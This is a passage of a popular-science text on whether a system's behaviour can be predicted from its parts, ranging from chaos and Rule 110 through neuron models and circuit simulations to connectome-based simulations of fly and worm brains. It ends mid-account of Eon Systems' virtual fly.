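In all these examples, someone who knows the connections can work out whether the system is stable. Predicting exactly where a system will be at a later time can be much harder. A single pendulum swings in a regular rhythm, but if you hang a second one from its end, lift both high and let go, the motion never settles into a pattern. Two releases that differ by less than anyone can see soon lead to completely different motions, even though both follow the same well-understood laws of mechanics.

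This is called sensitive dependence on starting conditions, and a system that shows it while staying within bounds is chaotic. A small error δ₀ in the starting state grows roughly as

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt),

where λ measures how fast nearby states separate. If we can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast is useful until about

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

The length of a reliable forecast grows only with the logarithm of the measurement precision. Suppose that errors double every second and we can tolerate an error of 1 degree. Measuring the starting angles to a thousandth of a degree gives a forecast good for ten seconds. Measuring them a thousand times more precisely, to a millionth of a degree, adds only ten more seconds.

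Errors also grow exponentially in the runaway pair at c = 2, but the displacement grows just as fast, so a 1% error in the initial sum stays at 1%. In a chaotic system, the state stays within a limited range while the error grows until it is about as large as that range.

Chaos can also come from parts that would each settle to rest alone. Nijholt and colleagues prove that connecting such parts by diffusion can make the network chaotic. Each part needs at least four variables, and the network must not be too symmetrical (a hub with spokes is asymmetrical enough). Their theorem shows that suitable reactions and diffusion rates exist, but not how often such networks occur in nature.

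Even a perfect measurement of the starting state does not always solve the problem, as Rule 110, a cellular automaton much simpler than the Game of Life, shows. It consists of a single row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, which all change together. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) gives the whole rule in one sentence: a 0 becomes a 1 if the cell to its right is a 1, and a 1 becomes a 0 if both its neighbours are 1s. A lone 1 in a row of 0s grows into 11, then 111, then 1101. A cell and its two neighbours can be in only eight combinations, so eight tests reveal everything about how a cell behaves. The cells' arrangement is also simple, and their states can be measured without error.

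The physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, and Cook proved it in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*. The proof translates a computer program into a starting row, with a central pattern for the program's data and repeating patterns that extend on both sides. In the 2009 version, the string 01101001101000 appears at some point if and only if the program eventually stops.

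Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. If one existed, someone could write a program that applies the method to its own text, then runs for ever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs for ever". The method would be wrong about that program. So no general method can tell whether the string will ever appear in Rule 110. Such questions are called undecidable.

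Larsson (2012) notes in *Impartial games emulating one-dimensional cellular automata and undecidability* that the same questions are decidable for Rule 60, at least for starting rows of the kind that Cook used. Under Rule 60, a cell becomes 1 if it differs from its left neighbour and 0 if it does not. This is addition in which 1 + 1 = 0, so the effects of separate cells combine in the way that Mill described for forces, and this allows large shortcuts. To find a cell's value after 1,024 steps, we only need to compare its starting value with that of the cell 1,024 places to the left. Both rules can be stated in a sentence, but it is hard to tell from those sentences alone which rule has the shortcut.

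Cook's proof translates each problem into a starting row. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) followed this translation through every stage and proved that the time it takes grows only as a power of the size of the problem. That is far too little time for the translation to do all the computing, as a sceptic might otherwise suspect it does.

A better objection is that undecidability needs an infinite row and unlimited time. A ring of n cells has only 2ⁿ possible states, so it must eventually repeat itself, and we can settle any question about its future by running it until it repeats. But for 300 cells, that could take up to about 10⁹⁰ steps. We can also predict the state of one Rule 110 cell at any step t by working through the earlier steps, which takes about t² cell updates.

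We probably cannot skip most of that work. Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, proved that predicting t steps of Rule 110 is among the hardest problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time. A method that used many processors to jump far ahead would allow a similar speedup for every other problem in that class, which most computer scientists think is impossible. This makes Rule 110 an unusually well-supported example of weak emergence. For real, finite systems, its lack of a shortcut matters more than undecidability does.

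### Averages over very many parts

All this might suggest that a system with an enormous number of interacting parts is hopeless to predict, but a bottle of air shows otherwise. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Each one collides with others billions of times a second, and any error in its direction grows with each collision, so nobody can say where a particular molecule will be a millionth of a second from now. Yet the pressure is very nearly

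P = NkT/V,

where N is the number of molecules, T the temperature, V the volume and k a constant of nature. Nobody has to track a single molecule to use this formula.

Pressure is predictable because it is the average effect of a vast number of impacts. If N values vary independently, each with a spread of s, their average has a spread of s/√N. In 100 coin tosses, the share of heads typically differs from one half by 5 percentage points, and in a million tosses by 0.05 percentage points. For the molecules in a litre of air, 1/√N is about six parts in a trillion. The same cancelling of independent variations slows the growth of instability in May's criterion.

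The averages of a chaotic system can be predictable too. Forecasters can say in January that July will be warmer, without knowing the weather on any particular day.

This argument depends heavily on the parts varying independently. If every two parts have a correlation of just 0.01, perhaps because a shared cause acts on them all, the spread of the average never falls below a tenth of s, however many parts there are. Even for gases, the formula works only while the molecules are far enough apart to have little effect on each other. When steam cools and condenses at ordinary pressure, the attraction between its molecules pulls them together, and the volume shrinks by a factor of about 1,600. To predict this change, we need to know how the molecules interact, but we don't need to track each one.

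Rule 110 also becomes more predictable when we ask for less detail. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* groups its cells into blocks and looks for simpler rules that the blocks follow. One such rule turns every block to 0 and keeps it there, because certain strings can appear only in the first few steps. This correctly predicts something about the distant future of an undecidable system, but leaves out nearly everything interesting about it.

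Averaging does not always help either. *More Really is Different* (2008) constructs infinite lattices, similar to models of magnets, whose large-scale properties depend on the undecidable behaviour of a cellular automaton, so no general method can calculate those properties. These lattices are very different from a litre of air, where the molecules barely affect each other and no one has arranged them to compute anything.

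## What does a test of one neuron reveal about the circuit it belongs to?

Unlike the molecules in a bottle of air, neurons affect each other strongly and specifically, so their differences may not average out. Physiologists have nevertheless had one great success in predicting a whole, a spike in a single nerve fibre, from tests of its parts.

### From currents to a spike

In 1952, the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a mathematical model of the spike in the giant axon of the squid, a nerve fibre wide enough to hold an electrode. A spike is a feedback loop. When the voltage across the membrane rises, sodium ions flow in and raise it further, until the sodium flow shuts off and potassium ions flow out and bring the voltage back down. To measure these flows separately, Hodgkin and Huxley had to break the loop. They used a voltage clamp, a device that sets the voltage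 and then supplies whatever current will hold it there. They recorded how the sodium and potassium currents changed over time at each voltage, fitted equations to the results, and then closed the loop again in their calculations:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L).

Here V is the voltage, C the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I the current the experimenter injects. Conductance is how easily current flows. Each g is the membrane's maximum conductance for one current, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The last term is a small constant leak. The quantities m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and change with voltage and time. One way to read n⁴ is that potassium passes through a pathway only when all four of its independent gates are open, each with probability n. When n is one half, only a sixteenth of the pathways are open, so the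 potassium current starts slowly.

According to *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels*, the model accurately described the spike's shape over time, its threshold, how it travels along the axon, and the short period afterwards when the axon resists firing again. A clamped axon cannot fire a normal spike, so this was a real prediction from the parts and their arrangement. The parts were the currents, and their arrangement was unusually simple because they all cross the same membrane, depend on the same voltage and add up. Hodgkin and Huxley did not need to know what the parts were made of. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* notes that their papers never mention ion channels, the proteins through which the ions flow.

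### An average of working neurons

Experimenters can rarely measure every conductance in one cell, so they often measure different conductances in different animals and build a model neuron from the averages. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues tested this practice in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model* (2002). They first measured three potassium conductances in the same identified neuron from 22 crabs and found that each varied three- to fourfold.

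They then simulated 2,000 neurons with randomly chosen values for five conductances. Of these, 164 fired in bursts of exactly one spike. A model with the average conductances of those 164 fired three spikes per burst. Two of the one-spike neurons help to show why (conductances in millisiemens per square centimetre):

| Simulated neuron | Sodium | Potassium (the current that ends a spike) | Spikes per burst |
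|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| Second example | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Average of all 164 | 283 | 38 | 3 |

To fire a second spike, a cell needs enough potassium conductance to reset its membrane after the first spike and enough sodium conductance to start another. The first example has too little potassium conductance and the second has too little sodium conductance, so each stops at one spike. The average neuron has enough of both. On a graph of one conductance against the other, the one-spike neurons form an L, and their average falls in the empty space between its arms.

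More precise measurements would not have helped, because Golowasch and colleagues knew every value in their simulations exactly. Averaging loses track of which sodium value goes with which potassium value, and an experimenter can recover that only by measuring both in the same cell. The study does not show how often averaging fails in real neurons. Even in these simulations, it worked for neurons with two or more spikes per burst, since models built from their average values fired the right number of spikes.

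### The same cell in a slice and in a living brain

An experimenter who measures everything in one neuron in a brain slice still measures it without most of the input it would receive in a living brain. Physiologists have long suspected that this heavy input changes how a neuron responds, because active synapses open channels in the membrane and let current escape.

*Differences in the Electrophysiological Properties of Mouse Somatosensory Layer 2/3 Neurons* (Fernandez, Rahsepar and White, 2018) compared one type of neuron, from the part of the cortex that handles touch, in awake mice and in brain slices. The neurons' average electrical resistance was 84 megaohms in the living animals and 238 in slices. By Ohm's law, a steady current of 50 picoamperes would therefore shift the voltage by about 4 millivolts in the animal and 12 in the slice. Spikes also lasted more than twice as long in the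 living animals. Each extra picoampere added 0.10 spikes per second in the animals and 0.16 in slices, so slice measurements would overestimate the effect of added current on the animal's firing rate by about 60%.

Bombardment explained little of this. When Fernandez and colleagues silenced the surrounding neurons in awake mice with tetrodotoxin, the poison in pufferfish, the voltage fluctuations fell by almost 90%, but the resistance rose only from 131 to 147 megaohms. Imitating open synapses electronically in slices halved the cells' resistance but widened their spikes only from 0.77 to 0.91 milliseconds, compared with 1.82 in the living brain. Something else about the cells must differ between slices and the living brain, but the team did not identify it.

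These mice were resting and their neurons received only sparse input, so bombardment may matter more when the brain is more active. The electrodes used in the living animals also had higher resistance, which can blur fast signals and might account for some of the extra spike width. *Repetitively burst-spiking neurons in reeler mice*, however, cites three earlier papers as evidence that the electrical properties of cortical cells do not differ much between slices and living brains.

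A slice might still reveal which neurons are most active in the animal, even if every measurement made in it differs from the true value in the living brain. Heredi, Olah and colleagues (2025), in *Increased excitatory synapse size in hippocampal place cells compared to silent cells*, tested this by studying the same neurons in living mice and then in slices. They trained mice to run along a virtual corridor and recorded the activity of about 1,000 neurons at a time in the hippocampus, a region important for navigation. About half the neurons stayed silent in any one session. Many others were place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot. The researchers then cut slices and managed to test 17 of the neurons they had recorded.

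A neuron's activity in the living mouse did not correlate significantly with its resting voltage, its resistance or its threshold for firing. With only 17 neurons, a correlation has to be about 0.5 to reach significance, so the study could have missed a weaker one. In other mice, the team found that place cells had larger spines than silent cells. Spines are the small knobs on which a neuron receives most of its excitatory synapses, and larger spines usually have stronger synapses. The difference between active and silent neurons therefore seems to lie at least partly in their connections, which these electrical tests do not measure.

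### Cells that burst only when connected

The effect of connections is easier to see in a much smaller circuit, the stomatogastric ganglion. This cluster of about 30 neurons moves the stomach of crabs and lobsters. Some of them produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts of spikes one after another, repeating about every second and a half in lobsters. The first group is a pacemaker and keeps bursting when isolated. The other two, called LP and PY, are silent or spike slowly when experimenters cut them off from the rest.

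The circuit makes the LP and PY neurons burst by inhibiting them. Each burst from the pacemaker silences both, and when it ends, they rebound and fire bursts of their own, LP first and PY slightly later. Injecting a constant positive current into an isolated cell would not reveal this rebound, but briefly inhibiting the cell would. So testing an isolated cell can measure what it contributes, but the tester needs to know something about the circuit to choose the right test.

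Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated this circuit with one model neuron for each group. They chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, all of which behaved in isolation like real neurons of their type. Seven synapses joined them. The researchers tried four of these at five strengths and three at six, which gives

(5 × 5 × 6) × (5⁴ × 6³) = 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000 circuits.

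Prinz and colleagues simulated every circuit, and about 20% produced bursts in the right order. They then compared 15 features of each rhythm, such as the length of the bursts and the gaps between them, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of all those simulated, all 15 features fell within the lobsters' range.

In simulations, each of the 150 combinations of cells produced a realistic rhythm with some sets of synapses, on average about 3,000 of the 135,000, but none did with all synapses set to zero. We therefore can't predict whether the circuit will work from tests of the isolated cells, even if those tests are perfect. Knowing the wiring and the strength of every synapse is not enough either, because circuits with identical synapses but different cells produced very different rhythms.

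People often cite this study for its finding that very different circuits can produce almost the same rhythm. This makes it hard to infer a circuit's parts from its rhythm, but does not by itself prevent predicting the rhythm from the parts. If we know all the parts and connections of one circuit, the existence of thousands of others that behave alike does not affect the prediction.

The length of the circuit's cycle did depend mostly on one component, the pacemaker. Fast, medium and slow rhythms came from different versions of it, so testing the pacemaker alone gives a fair idea of the cycle length. The same test is much less useful for predicting whether LP and PY will fire in the right order.

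How much real circuits differ from each other is less certain. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models can settle this. Measurements in real animals show variation, but less than the simulations allowed. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that many important properties of the real circuit vary two- to sixfold, whereas most synapses in the successful models ranged from absent to the strongest value tested. Marder also reports that crabs' rhythms withstand large changes in conditions such as temperature and acidity, but extreme changes make them break down in ways that reveal differences between the animals. Testing the whole circuit under normal conditions would not have shown those differences.

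### One wiring diagram, several circuits

Even a full description of the cells and synapses holds only for one chemical environment, because substances called neuromodulators change how neurons and synapses respond to other signals. Dopamine, for example, alters a potassium current in stomatogastric neurons, which shifts when in the cycle they fire. Prinz and colleagues note that the pyloric circuit produces many different patterns under different modulators, although its wiring stays the same.

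In 2013, the neuroscientists Cori Bargmann and Eve Marder argued that one wiring diagram, or connectome, can contain several working circuits, and that the modulators present help determine which of them operates. Researchers have since simulated parts of the fly brain from its connectome. But according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, the maps still leave out electrical synapses, through which current passes directly from cell to cell.

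If ten modulators can each be present or absent, there are 1,024 combinations in which to test each cell, even without varying the doses. Many experiments test only one combination, a plain salt solution with no modulators added.

### Disabling every transistor in a chip

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tests whether neuroscientists would understand a circuit if they had a perfect wiring diagram, knew exactly how each component behaves, and could disable any component. The circuit is the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with 3,510 switching transistors. Other researchers had already reconstructed its wiring from microscope images.

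The parts and their arrangement were enough to predict what the chip would do. A simulation built from the wiring diagram and the simple rule that each transistor follows ran the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording then treated the simulated chip as if it were a brain. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

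| Effect of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game failed | 1,565 |
| One game failed | 186 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

Transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two binary digits, and none is specialised for any game, so it would be wrong to call any of the 186 a "*Donkey Kong* transistor". A game fails when its opening happens to use an operation that needs the disabled transistor. Jonas and Kording therefore think the results are unlikely to carry over to other games. This test was done in place, and it correctly identified which transistors each game needed to start, but it did not show what they do.

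Recording from the transistors was misleading too. Some switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although they had no direct role in setting it. Most pairs of transistors seemed nearly independent, but when the researchers treated 64 transistors as independent, they badly mispredicted how often many of them would switch together.

Brains differ from microprocessors in many ways, including that they can sometimes reassign the work of a damaged area, but many of the differences should make the chip easier to study. It has one type of transistor and no randomness, whereas a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. A better objection to the experiment is that starting up a video game uses many operations at once. Jonas and Kording agree that disabling transistors would have revealed more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation,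 such as addition. Their results therefore count most strongly against experiments that disable parts during complicated behaviour.

### Predicting a worm from its joint activity

Neuroscientists do not have an exact rule for each neuron, even in the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302. In *A quantitative model of conserved macroscopic dynamics predicts future motor commands*, Brennan and Proekt (2019) instead started from recordings of many neurons working together. Other researchers had held five worms still and recorded about 100 neurons in each. The neurons nevertheless produced motor commands, the patterns of activity that accompany crawling forwards, crawling backwards or turning in a free worm.

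Only 15 neurons were clearly identifiable in all five worms, and most of these behaved differently from one worm to another during at least one command, even though the worms were genetically identical. Within a single worm, Brennan and Proekt could use the neurons' past activity to recognise the start of a backward command. But when they averaged the activity over four worms and used the result to recognise the same command in the fifth, they did no better than chance. Averaging across individuals had also failed for Golowasch and colleagues, who used the properties of simulated cells rather than recordings from neurons in place.

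Brennan and Proekt then built a model that leaves out the activity of individual neurons and describes the nervous system's state with two variables. The neurons' joint activity tends to follow two loops, which roughly correspond to forward and backward crawling. The two variables are which loop the system is on and how far along it is.

The researchers tested the model on 11 other worms from a later study. It used the current position on a loop to predict how long a backward command would last before a forward one replaced it. Predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.74, and the predictions reached up to 30 seconds ahead. They were clearly better than predictions based only on how long backward commands usually last. The comparison used average times for each position on the loop, so it shows the model can predict when a switch is likely, but not the exact moment of every switch.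 The worms also could not move, and worms that can crawl and sense their surroundings might follow the loops differently.

When Brennan and Proekt rebuilt the model from one neuron at a time, several neurons involved in backward crawling could each still predict how long commands lasted about as well as all 15 together. One of them, RIML, was about 75% as informative as the full set, although its activity during backward commands differed consistently between worms. A model built on ALA, a neuron with little role in crawling, was not predictive. The predictive neurons were connected to the rest of the nervous system throughout the recordings, so their activity also reflected what the other neurons were doing.

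## Can an animal's behaviour be computed from its wiring diagram?

Brennan and Proekt forecast a worm's motor commands from recordings of its neurons, without using the wiring. Researchers have mapped the wiring diagram, or connectome, of the fruit fly's whole brain, so they can now try starting from the wiring instead, by simulating it on a computer and comparing the results with what real flies do. This approach predicts behaviour from the parts and their arrangement, although the simulations so far include very little about the individual neurons.

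### From synapse counts to spikes

To make a connectome, researchers slice a brain into extremely thin sections, image them with an electron microscope, and trace each neuron from one section to the next. The resulting map shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses. A simulation also needs the strength of each synapse, whether it excites or inhibits, and how the receiving neuron responds, none of which the map shows.

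Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, filled these gaps as simply as they could for 127,400 neurons. They made all the neurons identical. Inputs push a neuron's voltage up or down, the voltage leaks back towards rest, and the neuron fires and resets if its voltage reaches a threshold. A connection's strength is its number of synapses. The team set the signs using software that predicts from the images which transmitter each neuron releases. They treated neurons that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and all others as excitatory.

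With time in milliseconds and voltage in millivolts, a neuron's voltage v and its input g follow

20 dv/dt = −(v + 52) + g
5 dg/dt = −g.

When an upstream neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 times the number of synapses, or falls by that amount if the upstream neuron is inhibitory. The neuron fires at −45 millivolts, 7 millivolts above rest. Because g fades quickly, one spike through one synapse raises the voltage by only about 0.04 millivolts. A single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to fire a resting neuron, so most neurons fire only when several inputs arrive close together.

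Shiu and colleagues fitted only the 0.275 and took the other values from earlier models and recordings. They chose 0.275 so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive the motor neuron MN9 to about 80% of its maximum. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

Golowasch and colleagues showed that a neuron given the average properties of a group of cells can behave unlike the cells that were averaged, so a model that gives every cell in a brain the same properties may not predict the animal's behaviour.

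### Which neurons make a fly extend its proboscis?

The model did surprisingly well. Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The model had predicted that 11 types would lift it, and 10 of them did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but most types don't lift the proboscis, so answering "no" every time would have been right about 92. Its more impressive result was finding 10 of the 14 effective types with only one false alarm. Across all 164 predictions that the team could check, 91% were right. Excluding this screen, 84% were right.

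Some of the correct predictions were new. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, but too weakly to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Tests on living flies confirmed both predictions.

Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the fly's antennae connect directly to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, which matched recordings from living flies. This would have been hard to predict from synapse counts alone. In the model, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit the grooming neuron.

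To test whether the specific wiring mattered, Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection weights 100 times. Sugar-sensing neurons drove MN9 in every simulation with the real weights, but in only one of the 100 shuffled networks. The exact strength of a synapse mattered less, since at least 85% of the predictions remained correct when it was raised or lowered by 30% from 0.275. Treating glutamate as excitatory had a larger effect, because bitter tastes then no longer suppressed feeding.

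These successes are in predicting which neurons drive a particular output. Shiu and colleagues do not expect the model's firing rates to be accurate. They also expect it to do badly on circuits with much neuromodulation or ongoing inhibition. This is because its neurons are silent until something drives them, and inhibiting a silent neuron does nothing. This may explain why the model missed a cell type called Phantom, which makes living flies extend the proboscis. Phantom seems to inhibit a neuron that holds back feeding, but in the model that neuron is already silent.

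### Adding a nerve cord and a body

Walking also needs the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated 172,433 neurons from the brain and nerve cord of one female fly. They kept all of Shiu and colleagues' parameters, including the 0.275, and ran the network both alone and inside a simulated body.

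One version of the network, "as read", uses the predicted sign and count for every synapse. In the other, the "matched variant", one class of synapse was weakened until the network's responses to odours resembled those of real flies.

| Result | Network | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 15 known pathways pass outright | As read | No body |
| Silencing cell types together does far more than the sum of silencing each | As read | No body |
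| Flies reach 95% of odour sources, against 18% after rewiring | As read | In the body |
| Flies reach 2% of sources when their commands are replayed without senses | As read | In the body |
| A realistic share of neurons responds to an odour | Matched variant | No body |
| Flies learn to avoid an odour only if punishment accompanies it | Matched variant | In the body |

For the pathway tests, Minnick and colleagues stimulated neurons whose roles earlier experiments had established. They wrote down in advance three conditions for passing: the signal had to reach its target, it had to fail to do so in a rewired network, and the result had to meet a criterion based on how real flies behave. Seven of the 15 pathways met all three. For example, neurons that detect approaching objects made the giant fibre, which triggers an escape jump, fire about 45 times a second, but not at all after rewiring.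 Four more pathways passed only in part or with some change to the model, and four failed.

Some of the seven passes are weaker than others. In one, sugar drives MN9, but Shiu and colleagues had already used that response, in another fly's connectome, to set the strength of a synapse. Two other tests, of steering neurons, passed because the neurons raised the activity of leg motor neurons on their own side. In the simulated body, this turns the fly away from that side, whereas real flies turn towards it.

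The steering problem also arises because the network is silent. In a walking fly, at least one of these neurons works by shortening the strides of the legs on its own side, and a silent network produces no strides to shorten. In the body tests, stimulating another steering neuron, the left DNa01, turned the simulated fly 219 degrees to the right when its smell neurons were silent, but 86 degrees to the left, the correct direction, when they fired 40 times a second. The wiring was the same both times, so wiring alone could not have predicted which way the fly would turn.

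Another failure was due to a connection missing from the connectome. The giant fibre makes the fly jump by activating a motor neuron, but the connectome contains only 13 chemical synapses between them, about 0.5% of the motor neuron's input, and the signal did not get through in the simulation. In living flies, an electrical synapse also joins the two cells, but the connectome does not record it. When Minnick and colleagues added a connection equivalent to 104 chemical synapses on each side, the motor neuron fired 19 times a second. With 208, it fired once for every spike in the giant fibre.

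In this model, pathways generally worked if they supplied about 2% or more of their target's input. This threshold is a useful guide to which parts of a connectome to trust, but relying on it would have led to the wrong prediction that the giant fibre cannot make a fly jump.

### Finding the source of an odour

Minnick and colleagues then put the network, wired as in the diagram, in its simulated body. They had 20 simulated flies, differing only in their random inputs and starting conditions, search nine walled arenas for 32 odour sources. The flies reached 95% of the sources, compared with 18% for flies with a rewired network and 7% for a random walk at the same speed. The rewiring gave every connection a random target, but each neuron kept its number of inputs and outputs, and each connection kept its sign and number of synapses. Every intact fly reached at least 27 sources, while the rewired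 flies reached at most 11.

The wiring produced only part of this behaviour, because the researchers wrote two rules to connect the network to the body. One converts odours and approaching objects into the firing of sensory neurons, and the other converts the network's output into steps and turns. To steer by smell, the second rule directly compares the odour on the fly's left and right. The network supplies a single number called the valence, the activity of neurons that promote approach minus that of neurons that promote avoidance. The fly turns towards the stronger smell if the valence is positive and away from it if the valence is negative.

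The valence comes from the mushroom body, a brain region that flies use to learn about odours. In a smaller arena, flies without a mushroom body found none of the three sources, but they found all three when the researchers fixed the valence at its usual value. A constant could replace the region in this task. The real wiring carried the smell signal through several layers of neurons and produced a valence of 1.41, whereas the rewired network produced only 0.11. This is an achievement for an untrained network, but, as Minnick and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that the connectome computed where to turn.

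The rewired network was also much less active. Only 2% of its mushroom-body neurons were active in a recorded run, compared with 77% in the intact network. A rewired network with its activity turned back up would be a tougher comparison.

In another test, the team recorded each fly's leg commands, turned the fly 30 degrees from its original starting direction, and replayed the commands with the network's output ignored. The flies reached 2% of the sources, compared with 94% when they started at the same angle with their senses working. Predicting a fly's path therefore requires information about its body and surroundings as well as its brain.

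### A realistic search with an unrealistic response to odours

In real flies, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, the neurons that carry odour signals within the mushroom body. In the network taken directly from the wiring diagram, an odour activated 68% of them. Even when two odours stimulated entirely different receptors, the most active 5% of cells overlapped by 90%. Once the network had been switched on, 67% of the Kenyon cells kept firing without any odour.

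The flies could still find their targets because each arena contained only one odour. Watching them search would not have revealed that their brains hardly distinguished one smell from another.

The cause was a feedback loop in the fly's first smell-processing centre, where some neurons excite their neighbours, which excite them in return. In living flies, much of this excitation passes through electrical synapses. The model has no electrical synapses and instead treats every chemical synapse of these neurons as fully excitatory. Minnick and colleagues reduced these neurons' output to 0.15 of its original strength, the highest value they tried that met their target for realistic odour responses. A median of 6.8% of Kenyon cells then responded across eight odours. This matches real flies, but the output strength was chosen to produce realistic responses, so the match is not evidence that the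 wiring alone predicts them.

The change also affected learning, which the researchers had not fitted. They simulated punishment by weakening the synapses from active Kenyon cells onto certain output neurons. In the network as read, none of 20 flies approached the odour after training, but punishment without the odour had the same effect because the Kenyon cells fired even when the odour was absent. In the matched variant, flies avoided the odour only if it had accompanied the punishment, and all 20 flies punished without it still reached its source.

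The same loop also made experiments on single cell types misleading. Working with the network as read, the team silenced the 11 types of excitatory neuron in the loop one at a time. Silencing the largest type lowered the share of active Kenyon cells from 68% to 50%, while silencing any of the others left it between 66% and 68%. If the 11 effects simply added up, silencing all the types together would leave 40% active, but it left 3%. Each type was largely dispensable because the others could keep the loop going. Even with perfect measurements, someone who silenced only one type at a time would have concluded that ten of the 11 barely mattered.

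### Where the worm departs from its wiring

The roundworm *C. elegans* should be an easier case than the fly, since it has far fewer neurons and researchers have had its connectome for decades. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) activated neurons in the head one at a time with light and recorded the others, using 113 worms. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. They then simulated the same experiment from the connectome.

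Pairs that the simulation predicted would respond strongly tended to respond more than the rest. But it predicted the size of each response poorly. Its R² was below zero, so guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. The agreement stayed poor even when the researchers fitted the strengths and signs of the synapses to the measurements, without adding new connections, so errors in those strengths and signs don't fully explain the mismatch.

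One reason is that neurons also signal without synapses. They release neuropeptides, small molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells with the right receptors. Stimulating a neuron called RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron it has no direct connection to. The shortest routes through the connectome take two or three steps and depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four mapped worms. In mutants that cannot release neuropeptides normally, these responses shrank or disappeared. Across all pairs of neurons, the mutants' signals matched the wiring somewhat better, though still poorly.

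Randi and colleagues also used their measured signals to predict how neurons' activity would rise and fall together in undisturbed worms. These predictions, based on testing neurons inside the worm, were better than those based on the connectome. The worms were immobilised and came from an engineered strain that moves less than normal, so the exact signals may differ in healthy, crawling animals. Some of the disagreement may also come from the simulation's assumptions about timing and how neurons respond.

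Wiring predicted activity better in the fly study than in the worm study, but the fly test was much easier. Randi and colleagues scored the size of the response in every pair of worm neurons they could measure, whereas Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about two well-studied fly circuits. Neuropeptides may also matter more in the worm, because they can drift across its tiny head quickly.

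### What a connectome leaves open

In Prinz and colleagues' simulations, circuits with identical synapses but different cells behaved very differently. A pair of neurons shows how this can happen. If they push each other with strength c, the pair is stable only if c is below 1. A connectome gives the number of synapses between them, but c also depends on how strongly each neuron responds. With ten synapses, a response of 0.05 per synapse gives c = 0.5, and a response of 0.2 gives c = 2. The two pairs have identical connectomes, but only the first is stable.

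In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this problem in larger networks. They used one simulated network, the "teacher", in place of a real brain. A second network, the "student", had the same connections, but its neurons' properties, such as how strongly each responds to input, were unknown. They adjusted these properties until the student reproduced the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also reproduced the activity of the rest. Two of the teachers used real fly wiring, one from a circuit for movement in larvae and the other from a circuit that tracks the direction an adult fly is facing.

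*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* reports that the connectome was often not enough to determine what a network performing a particular task would do. Adding recordings from a small number of neurons could be enough. The number needed depended on how many independent patterns the network's activity contained, not on the network's size. Without the connectome, a model given the same kind of recordings failed to predict the activity of the unrecorded neurons.

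Testing each neuron in a dish may not fill the gap. Neurons with very different internal properties can behave alike in isolation and then respond differently to the same disturbance (*Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators*, 2026).

Knowing a network's task can also supply some of the missing information. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues built a model from the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained its unknown properties so that it could detect motion (*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, 2024). The model's neurons then responded much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies. This method works only if researchers know what the circuit is for. A model that matches recordings may still not show how the circuit works. Qian et al. found that a network fitted to the activity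 of some of another network's neurons can work by a different mechanism, even when the single neurons in both behave alike (*Partial Observation Can Induce Mechanistic Mismatches in Data-Constrained RNNs*, 2024).

### A virtual fly and a worm that walks on six legs

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. In the company's video, a virtual fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean its antennae, walks on and starts to eat. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company combined Shiu and colleagues' brain model with Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model and a published model of the fly's body. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the brain model, is Eon's head of engineering.

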